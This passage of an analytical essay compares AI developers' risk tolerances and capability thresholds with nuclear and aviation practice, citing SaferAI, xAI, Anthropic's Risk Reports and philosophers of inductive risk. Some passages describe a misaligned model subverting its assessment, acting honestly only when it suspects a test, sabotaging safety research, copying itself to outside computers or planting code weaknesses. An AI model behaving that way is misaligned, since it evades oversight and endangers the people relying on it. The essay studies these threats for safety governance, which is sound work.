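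Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two figures for an individual's annual risk of being killed by an accident at a nuclear site, one in ten thousand and one in a million. The risk from a new plant should be no higher than one in ten thousand. Once it falls below one in a million, inspectors need not press for further improvement. Between the two, the operator and inspector argue about which further safety measures are reasonably practicable, so much of the decision still rests on judgment about cost and benefit.

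These precedents show that a regulator can set a very small probability as a limit and that engineers can design to it. The comparison with AI is weak in three respects. First, AI developers lack failure records. xAI (2025) points out that people mostly use AI in private, which makes it harder for outsiders to report misuse.

Nuclear engineers also lack a long record of severe accidents, but they know how a reactor works. They can trace how smaller failures might combine to cause a severe accident, then calculate its probability from the probabilities of those failures. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to use the same technique. Nobody yet understands how a large model produces its behaviour well enough to list its parts and their failure rates, so expert opinion would have to fill many of the gaps.

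The most serious difference is that most of the AI risks developers test for involve a human adversary. The aviation limit covers failures of the aircraft's own systems, not the chance that someone will carry a bomb on board. Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a safety plan and tries another safeguard if the first one holds, so past rates of failure are a poor guide to future ones. With a model that acts on its own, the adversary could be the model itself, which Collman and colleagues say can actively subvert its assessment in a way that reactors and aircraft cannot. They treat this as a reason to hold AI developers to a higher standard than other industries, which is fair, but it also makes the numbers they want harder to produce.

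### How company policies score

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measures how far 12 companies' policies are from SaferAI's own proposal. It scores them against 65 criteria that its researchers derived from the framework by Campos and colleagues. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A policy could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion, and the researchers gave more weight to criteria they considered more important. Two researchers scored the policies, and two others checked the scores for consistency. They read only the formal policies, so companies got no credit for practices they described elsewhere. Commitments worded as "we may consider" scored lower than those worded as "we will".

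Anthropic came first overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance. Meta received 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%.

Companies often describe the harm they want to prevent. Meta scored 75% on that criterion for listing catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions. But no company scored above 10% for combining severity with probability, because none said how likely such a harm would have to be before the company found it unacceptable. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on their tolerance or justifying departures from the norms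 of other industries.

The graders themselves support quantified risk tolerances. SaferAI designed both the framework and the criteria, so a company that rejected such tolerances on principle would score badly here however well it managed its risks. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an AI company that came third overall. The researchers disclose this, describe their criteria as aspirational, and accept that they measured whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is. They also published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check what the policies contain, and the finding that none contains a quantified tolerance is solid.

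The study covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which the company has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 2026, after that change, and still advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". It advises OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable and tie them to tiers of risk. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, and gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

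The index gives SaferAI only partly independent support. It grades safety frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI, and the Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's terms for risk and control indicators in a sheet comparing earlier policies. The index's panel members also chose their own weights, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the lack of a numerical tolerance lowered any company's grade.

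### Numbers that do not limit risk

For almost a year xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published numerical limits that it called "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a system. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions in a biology and chemistry set that xAI had put together with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. For loss of control, the model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie.

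Anyone can check these limits against a test result, but neither is a limit on risk. xAI's figure is one question in 20, whereas the one-in-20 safeguard requirement for the first model in the invented example above meant that one attacker in 20 would get help. If each rewording of a refused request had an independent one-in-20 chance of an answer, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success after 14 attempts. In practice the chance could be much lower or much higher, depending on how closely the test questions resemble what attackers ask. To turn an answer rate into a risk, xAI would have to estimate how many people try, how persistent they are and how much an answer would help them. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company did not tie its limits to any particular threat scenario or safeguard.

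The dishonesty limit measures risk even less directly. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch blog, describes a test in which the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that says yes to please its employer has lied, but the lie is weak evidence about whether it would pursue its own goals against its developer's wishes. A model with such goals might behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. The benchmark also counts evasions and refusals as not dishonest, so a model could stay below the 50% limit while rarely giving an honest answer.

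xAI also did not keep to the limit. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, a week after publishing the policy in August 2025. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that people would use it mainly for coding. That may have been a sensible judgment about risk, but it was qualitative, and xAI let it override the numerical limit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticised xAI for not specifying how a breach of its thresholds would lead to any safeguard.

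The company kept both limits when it revised the policy in December 2025, but the version that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits them. In that version, xAI (2026) promises to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and to consult risk tiers and apply safety margins before accepting the remaining risk. This is much closer to the procedure SaferAI proposes. But the policy gives no figures for these estimates or for the risk xAI would accept, so outsiders can check less than they could before.

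## Intermediate positions: estimates behind thresholds, and risk judgments in words

Some developers and researchers want risk estimates to inform these decisions but don't want to base the decisions on a number alone. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would use estimates to set capability thresholds. Anthropic now publishes an overall judgment of risk in words. European Union law requires companies to consider the likelihood and severity of harm, but the code of practice lets them sort models by capability.

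### Using estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first choose a risk tolerance. For instance, it might decide that its model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. The company then maps the ways a model could contribute to that harm and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company then makes decisions mainly by testing its models against it.

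SaferAI also derives a threshold from a risk tolerance, but it would make a company pause whenever estimated risk exceeded the limit. Koessler and colleagues would not let an estimate alone determine where a company sets its threshold or whether it goes ahead with a release.

Setting a risk tolerance means choosing which risks to count together and over what period, as well as a number. US regulators used to limit three dangers of rocket launches (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) to about 30 in a million each, and later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million. The total risk allowed hardly changed, since the three earlier limits added up to about 90 in a million. A yearly limit fits the business cycle, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

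The company also needs a baseline. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the risk that AI adds. They would state this risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. It is less clear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it includes models that competitors are expected to release, each company could justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will.

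Other industries give little guidance on how much risk to accept. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British regulators accepted one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators considered one in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company that borrowed a limit from another industry would still have to explain why it chose that limit.

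### What a tolerance adds to a threshold

The main reason to start from risk is that a capability threshold may be set for the wrong capability. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to focus more on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm than on how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too lax, but it can also make it too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or face obstacles that the model doesn't help them overcome. A company that estimated the likelihood of harm might therefore find good reason to relax a safeguard.

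Estimates in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company compare cyber risks with biological ones and put its effort where it would prevent the most harm. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a company could do this without setting a limit on risk. But committing to a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

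A company can counter the temptation to keep estimates below the limit by splitting the work among several assessors. Each would judge how much a model helps with one stage of a biological attack: planning it, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it or releasing it. No assessor would then control the final figure. Regulators could also produce their own estimates, though they would need a lot of expertise.

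The strongest argument against risk tolerances is still that risk estimates are poor, partly because nobody holds all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on potential attackers. Koessler and colleagues also accept that setting a tolerance requires hard value judgments, such as how much weight to give future generations. Like SaferAI, they reply that companies already make such judgments without stating them.

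An example shows why they want estimates to inform decisions without determining them. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance that a model contributes to a certain catastrophe. Its experts estimate the risk from unprotected models at three levels of performance on a test, but their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

| Score on the test | Lowest estimate | Middle estimate | Highest estimate |
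|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

If the company trusts the lowest estimates, it can wait until models score above 80% before adding safeguards. With the middle estimates, the threshold is 60%, and with the highest it is 40%. The tolerance narrows the choice, since even the most optimistic expert would not allow an unprotected model that scored 90%, but the company needs another basis for choosing a threshold between 40% and 80%. Koessler and colleagues suggest using expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as having several independent safeguards.

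They suggest a similar role for estimates at release. A model that exceeded the tolerance might trigger another round of tests by outsiders, or a notice to the board or the regulator, who could have the power to stop the release.

An obvious objection is that if risk estimates are too unreliable to decide one release, it is odd to use them to set a threshold for many. Koessler and colleagues answer that the two methods can correct each other, because capability tests are more certain, while a new risk estimate can show that a threshold is out of date. This works only if the company repeats the estimates, since test scores do not reflect changes such as a rise in the number of attackers.

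The proposal also has a loophole. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a threshold that its own estimates suggest is too high, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. The estimates are so uncertain that a company will nearly always have a reason to distrust them. The exception would be safer if the company had to publish the estimates along with its reasons for setting them aside.

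### Berkeley's cautious thresholds

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful that estimates can produce a usable threshold. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, they respond to Koessler and colleagues that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield only "a very broad plausible range".

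They would still have companies quantify likelihood and severity where possible, add qualitative assessments, and compare each model with a suitable base case to distinguish a "minimal" increase in risk from a "substantial" one. They would then leave a margin of safety, aiming for "good, not perfect" thresholds that lean toward caution when data are scarce. In the example above, that suggests a threshold near 40%.

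This is a reasonable way to deal with a wide range of estimates, but a single expert's unusually high estimate can lower the threshold for everyone. A company or regulator would therefore need a rule for deciding which estimates are credible enough to count.

Raman and colleagues' working paper of November 2024 dealt with capabilities that malicious people could exploit. After consulting outside experts, they extended it to harms that build up gradually, including large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. Capability thresholds suit these harms poorly, and limits on the harm itself make more sense. A model that screens job applicants, for example, may discriminate because of a flaw, and a more capable model might discriminate less.

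In the Berkeley recommendations, Raman and colleagues want companies, governments and other groups to decide on thresholds together. They do not propose standard severity scales or definitive likelihoods.

### What Anthropic's Risk Reports must contain

A risk tolerance can be stated in words rather than as a number. Koessler and colleagues give the example "only proceed if risk is deemed low", though they found such limits very uncommon in regulation. Anthropic's current policy comes close to this approach.

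The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers at least four threats: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research and development. For each threat, Anthropic must present its evidence about what its models can do, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and assess the absolute risk that remains. It must then judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

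The policy also requires Anthropic to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' if it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and defends its decision partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

The policy still includes capability thresholds, but they now mostly identify what a developer has to argue. At the threshold for help with known weapons, for example, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Such an argument resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic stopped listing the exact controls for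 future models because it found such lists too rigid.

The policy sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with examples such as existential threats, rather than a legal definition. A Risk Report can therefore conclude that a risk is acceptable without stating how likely the harm is or exactly how bad it would have to be to count as catastrophic.

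This approach is attractive because the company can consider everything it knows. A test score leaves out safeguards, incidents and the way people actually use a model, while a single probability may suggest more precision than the evidence allows. A written argument can include all of this and show readers where it is weak. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because the August 2026 report disclosed alarming information that the company could have withheld. His earlier post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, identifies flexibility as the policy's basic design principle. That flexibility is also the main reason for concern, since Anthropic has not published a limit that determines in advance when it should conclude that the risk is "too high".

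### Whether "very low" can be checked

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment several times, so readers can see how much its words convey. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 posed "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". It called the risk for Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August 2026 it raised the rating to "low".

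These ratings make clear that the risk rose, but not by how much. The Mythos Preview rating shows that risk can grow noticeably without leaving its category. Anthropic disclosed the increase, but a company that wanted to hide one could have repeated "very low". The ratings are even less useful for comparing companies, because one developer may call a risk "low" that another would call "moderate".

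*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, lists all four ratings from August. Each was "low", though Anthropic expressed substantial uncertainty about novel weapons, and its best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguished between models. Cyberattacks are not one of the four threats, so they had no chapter or rating and an overall rating of "low" would not cover them, even though the post identifies cyber capability as the largest source of change in the document.

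One of the ratings corrected an earlier one. Anthropic discovered that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms, where people rate and compare a model's answers, between May 2025 and April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic then raised its earlier rating for known weapons to "low". A verbal rating can therefore respond to new facts, but readers cannot tell from a one-step change whether Anthropic thinks the true risk had been slightly higher than it believed or ten times higher.

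A company can make such words easier to compare by tying each one to a numerical range. Koessler and colleagues describe scales that might define one category as a 1–5% likelihood and another as 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. Experts who could not agree on whether a risk was 2% or 4% could then agree on its category, and outsiders would know what range that category covers.

### Combining verbal grades

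An overall rating also depends on how the company combines smaller judgments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) does this in unusual detail for misalignment, grading each step in words. For example, it concludes that unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in many situations is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists.

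*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the LessWrong forum, explains the structure. Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research, copying itself to outside computers or inserting hidden weaknesses in code. It separates misalignment it has already observed, unknown misalignment that is widespread in a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, the calculation is roughly:

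risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × chance that safeguards fail

Anthropic then adds the three results to the risk from routes it has not covered and from people or models that deliberately build in misalignment. For observed misalignment, the first factor is high because the company has seen examples, so the case for low risk depends on limited harm and working safeguards. For widespread unknown misalignment, the case depends mostly on the misalignment being very unlikely to exist.

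Laying out the argument this way is valuable because a critic can attack a particular step. But verbal grades are harder to combine than numbers, and unless readers use the same scale, they can agree with every grade and still disagree about the risk. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and thinks safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work would fail 40% of the time. The combined chance is 2%. A reader who takes the same phrases to mean 0.5% and 30% gets 0.15%, about one-thirteenth as much.

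Verbal grades also make it easy to overlook a weakness that several arguments share. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" rating with four arguments, two concluding that the misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can together support a stronger conclusion, but only if they could fail separately. The LessWrong post points out that many of the report's arguments assume that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that assumption is wrong, the absence of evidence for misalignment is much less reassuring.

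The effect can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was a 20% chance of such misalignment before anyone looked at the evidence. Two arguments each cut the odds by half and two cut them to a third. If the arguments are independent, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that models can hide their behaviour well enough to make all four arguments worthless. In that case the chance stays at 20%, and the overall figure is:

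0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.6%

The shared assumption makes the risk almost four times as high. A company could make this mistake with numbers too, but readers could see from a written calculation that the company had treated the arguments as independent.

The LessWrong post finds other parts of the case unsatisfying, including the claim that the eight routes are sufficient. The post's author takes Anthropic's reason to be essentially that these were the best its staff could think of. Anthropic's rating of "low" for unknown routes is no easier to verify than the percentage Collman and colleagues wanted.

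### What outside reviewers could establish

External reviews are the best available test of whether outsiders can assess a risk judgment expressed in words. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was "very low". METR examined this claim in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concluded that the report did not adequately support it, and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument.

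For the August report, METR had much more access, including a private version and extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

These two findings are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk becomes high. But they show that the choice of method can affect a decision. A company that followed a precautionary trigger would add safeguards in response to the possible crossing, while one that followed its overall judgment might see no need for them. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is crossed when automation doubles the rate of AI progress. The company revised that definition in both April and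 July 2026, admitting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a verbal rating and can disagree with it in public, but they have a harder time saying how wrong it is. METR's objection in February would have been more informative if Anthropic had published a numerical risk estimate and METR had replied with its own, even if both had wide ranges.

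How much a review can establish also depends on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in the reasoning, but they are unlikely to discover evidence the company left out.

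### Risk tiers in European law

The European Union deals with the same problem through law. Under the part of its AI Act quoted by Koessler and colleagues, measures to manage systemic risk from general-purpose models must be proportionate to the risk and take into account its "severity and probability". The models covered include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

That wording requires a judgment about likelihood but not a figure. International risk standards, which Koessler and colleagues follow, recognise likelihood scales that use numbers, ranges or words such as "likely". A company that called a harm unlikely but severe would have considered both likelihood and severity, though a regulator might struggle to tell whether the safeguards were proportionate.

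The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a more specific procedure. Its second draft, which Raman and colleagues quote, called on companies to state the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model because their safeguards could not keep risk "below an unacceptable level". The code's risk tiers, as METR quotes them, are based on model capability, and risk estimates are optional. A company can therefore set its tiers without a numerical tolerance, much as most companies already do.

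This arrangement has a practical advantage over Anthropic's policy because it makes a company define its tiers before it knows where its next model will fall. It also lets estimates play a larger part as they improve. But if each company decides for itself what level of risk is unacceptable, two companies with equally dangerous models can reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the procedure. Outsiders may learn little from such a process, as with xAI's policy of June 2026.

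Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk tolerances. A regulator could publish a common scale of likelihood and severity and state which combinations it would not accept, without demanding precise estimates. Companies could then keep using capability tiers, but they would have to explain how each tier kept them within the regulator's limit.

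## What a threshold implies about probability and harm

To test SaferAI's charge that every capability threshold contains a risk tolerance, we can ask what a developer would have to believe for its threshold to make sense. Suppose the developer wants to minimize its expected cost, counting each possible loss as its size multiplied by its probability. We can then use simple algebra to work out what its choices imply about risk. The AI model examples in this part of the argument use invented numbers.

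### When a safeguard is worth its cost

Let p be the yearly probability that an unprotected model contributes to a catastrophe, and L the loss if it does. A safeguard costs C a year and removes a fraction r of that probability. The expected loss is pL a year without the safeguard and (1 − r)pL with it, so the safeguard saves rpL. It is worth its expected cost when rpL exceeds C, which means:

p > C / (rL)

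The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 billion and a safeguard halves its probability. If the safeguard costs $20 million a year, the break-even probability is 0.04% a year, or one catastrophe in 2,500 years. At $2 billion a year, it rises to 4%, or one catastrophe in 25 years.

A developer that pays for the $20 million safeguard is therefore acting as if p were above 0.04%, but it doesn't need to know much more than that. An adviser who puts p at 0.1% and another who puts it at 10% would both approve that safeguard, though they would disagree about the $2 billion one. This supports the defenders of triggers when safeguards are cheap. When a safeguard is expensive, such as holding back a model for a year, the break-even probability may fall within the range of experts' estimates, and the developer then needs the risk estimate that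 the trigger was meant to make unnecessary.

The size of the loss also depends on a value judgment. A figure of $100 billion could stand for 10,000 deaths at $10 million each. Using $5 million instead would halve the loss and double the break-even probability to 0.08%. Similarly, a tenth of the loss requires ten times the probability. Karnofsky applied the same logic without numbers when he searched for threats, asking for a higher likelihood when the damage was smaller.

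### When a test result should trigger a safeguard

A precautionary trigger responds to a test result, so the developer has to decide which results should set it off. Let q be the probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous capability. Let a be the loss from a false alarm, which puts safeguards on a model that lacks the capability, and b the loss from a miss, which leaves a dangerous model without them. The loss b equals the extra expected harm minus the money saved on safeguards.

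Once the result is in, the developer should add safeguards if the expected cost of a miss is at least as large as the expected cost of a false alarm:

b × P(capability present, given the result) ≥ a × P(capability absent, given the result)

How far the result should change the developer's mind depends on its likelihood ratio. This is how many times more likely the result is from a model that has the capability than from one that lacks it. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test equal the odds before it, q/(1 − q), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the cut-off:

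likelihood ratio ≥ (a/b) × (1 − q)/q

The formula depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the developer can use it without putting a dollar value on either. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Jeffrey (1956) argues more generally that a choice between two actions requires only the ratios of certain differences in value.

Suppose q is 0.1 and a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The cut-off for the likelihood ratio is then 1/50 × 9, or 0.18. A ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative, and anything lower is evidence against the danger. The developer should therefore trigger safeguards even on some mildly reassuring results.

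For example, suppose that 20% of models with the capability would get a certain score, compared with 80% of models without it. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, and the score lowers the probability that the capability is present from 10% to 2.7%. The developer should still add safeguards, because missing the capability would do so much harm that safeguards are worth adding at any probability above about 2%. A score with a ratio of 0.125 would lower the probability to 1.4%, and the developer could do without them.

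The two formulas can be used together. If an unprotected model with the capability has a 2% yearly chance of causing the $100 billion loss, halving that chance saves $1 billion a year on average. Subtracting the safeguard's $20 million cost leaves $980 million as the cost of a miss, which is 49 times the cost of a false alarm. No test result could justify the $2 billion safeguard, because it would cost more than it saved even if the developer knew the model had the capability.

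The critics are therefore partly right. No test produces a likelihood ratio of exactly zero, so a developer that declares a capability ruled out must be using a cut-off above zero. Where that cut-off should be depends on how likely the capability is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### What outsiders can work out

Suppose an outsider knows that a developer uses a cut-off of 0.18. Many combinations of beliefs and values could have led to it. For example, someone who thought the capability was as likely to be present as absent would choose this cut-off if they considered a miss about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

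| Chance of the capability before the test | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Developer adds safeguards when the chance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 550 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50 | 2% |
| 50% | 5.6 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.6 | 62% |

The developer in the last row thinks a false alarm is worse than a miss, which many people would find troubling. The developer in the first row would accept hundreds of needless restrictions to avoid a single miss. Both respond to every test result in the same way, so although a threshold reflects a judgment about risk, you can't tell from the threshold alone which judgment the developer made.

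Outsiders usually know even less. A published threshold is a test score or a description of a capability. Turning it into a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often dangerous models get that score, and nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous with which to measure this.

SaferAI's claim therefore needs a qualification. A threshold is compatible with many risk tolerances, and the company that set it may not hold any of them. Its staff may have chosen a score of 60% because it was a round number, or because another company used it. The calculation also assumes that the developer minimises expected cost, which some decision rules don't do.

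Outsiders can still check a company's thresholds against each other. If a company has two possible responses to the same dangerous capability, and a false alarm costs ten times as much under one as under the other, the threshold for the more expensive response should be ten times as high if nothing else differs, at 1.8 instead of 0.18. A company that used the same threshold for both would have to explain why.

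A company could also publish its cost ratio, for example by saying that it would accept up to 50 false alarms to prevent one miss. This requires no forecast, so even a company that distrusts risk estimates could do it. If outsiders also knew the cut-off, they could calculate the implied value of q and ask whether 10% was plausible. They would have much less than the full risk estimate that SaferAI wants, but they could criticize the company's value judgment.

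### Rudner and Jeffrey on who should judge the evidence

Philosophers of science debated a similar problem in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, claims that scientists make ethical judgments while doing science, as well as when choosing what to study. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

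Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. An evaluator who reports that a test "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability has declined to accept the hypothesis that the model lacks it. A second evaluator with the same data, but more worried about false alarms, might report that the test does rule it out. The two would differ only about which mistake is worse, though they would seem to disagree about what the model can do.

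Rudner was describing the logic of accepting a hypothesis, and he did not say that scientists consciously weigh the consequences of error each time. He wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought of the problem in those terms. He wanted scientists to make such judgments deliberately, because leaving them to intuition puts part of the scientific method "scientifically out of control". SaferAI makes much the same complaint about capability thresholds.

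Jeffrey accepted that choosing when to accept a hypothesis requires a value judgment, but concluded that scientists should therefore report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

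AI developers also use one set of results for several decisions. If a developer plans to release the model with a 2.7% chance of having the dangerous capability to the public, where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it should add safeguards. For a small group of vetted vaccine researchers, a miss might be only ten times as bad, because few of them would misuse the model and the safeguards would block valuable work. The developer should then add safeguards only if the chance is above about 9%, so it can leave them off. A report of only "cannot rule out" doesn't distinguish between these cases, whereas a probability of 2.7% lets the developer decide each one. Anthropic made a choice of this kind when it released one model in two forms.

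Jeffrey also explains how someone can reasonably act on a hypothesis that is probably false. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defends searching for knowledge even though he may be wrong that anyone can find it. With the values Jeffrey assigns to success and wasted effort, the search is worthwhile even if the chance of success is as low as one in 1,000. A developer can likewise add safeguards to a model without claiming that the model is dangerous, and the rule may still be sound even if most of the developer's precautions turn out to be unnecessary.

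Rudner had already answered the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. By his argument, a scientist who reports a probability of 2.7% must accept the hypothesis that 2.7% is correct, and must decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's argument among the strongest objections to his own view, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

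Rudner's answer matters most when a small error in the probability would change the decision. If the developer acts at 2%, it makes little difference whether an evaluator reports 2.7% or 3%. If the evidence supports only a range of 1% to 10%, the evaluator can report that range, but the developer still has to decide what to do when the range includes its threshold.

### Value judgments inside the test

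*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises a more practical problem for Jeffrey. Scientists make choices throughout a study, and some affect the result in ways its users never see. Douglas illustrates this with research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer.

In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each examination produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they voted. Their count led Maine to relax its rules on dioxin.

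A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless may leave the public underprotected, while one who classes them all as cancer may lead to needless regulation of industry. Regulators who see only the final count don't know which approach the pathologist took.

A grader's strictness can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about laboratory work, with eight answers clearly right, seven clearly wrong and five arguable. A strict grader gives the model 40% and a lenient one gives it 65%. If the threshold is 60%, the model crosses it only with the lenient grader.

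Hiding each answer's group from the graders helps prevent bias, but Douglas shows that it doesn't always work. The rats given higher doses had visible liver damage, so pathologists could tell which slides were theirs. Graders in an uplift trial may likewise recognise plans written with an AI model's help. Even if they can't, how strictly they grade could change the measured uplift when one group produces more borderline plans than the other.

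A stricter statistical standard reduces false positives but produces more false negatives, and only a better test, such as a larger one, can reduce both. Douglas reports that a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. With only 50 rats at each dose, the Dow study could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. A dose that seemed harmless might therefore have had an effect too small for the study to detect. Countries that assumed dioxin had a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much of it in the environment as countries that did not.

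Small capability trials have the same limitation. If ten novices try a laboratory task with a model's help and all of them fail, the model may still be able to help some novices succeed. Even if each novice had a 26% chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in 20. Whether ten failures are enough to rule the capability out depends on how much harm could result from ruling it out wrongly.

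Douglas concludes that scientists must consider the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes, because nobody else can do so for the choices made inside a study. But she does not let values count as evidence. An evaluator may demand stronger proof of safety because a mistake could kill people, but may not treat the wish that a model is safe as evidence that it is. This distinction is hard to enforce when the evaluator works for the developer, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a lenient grader was trying to protect useful research or keep to a release date.

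### How far evaluators can stay neutral

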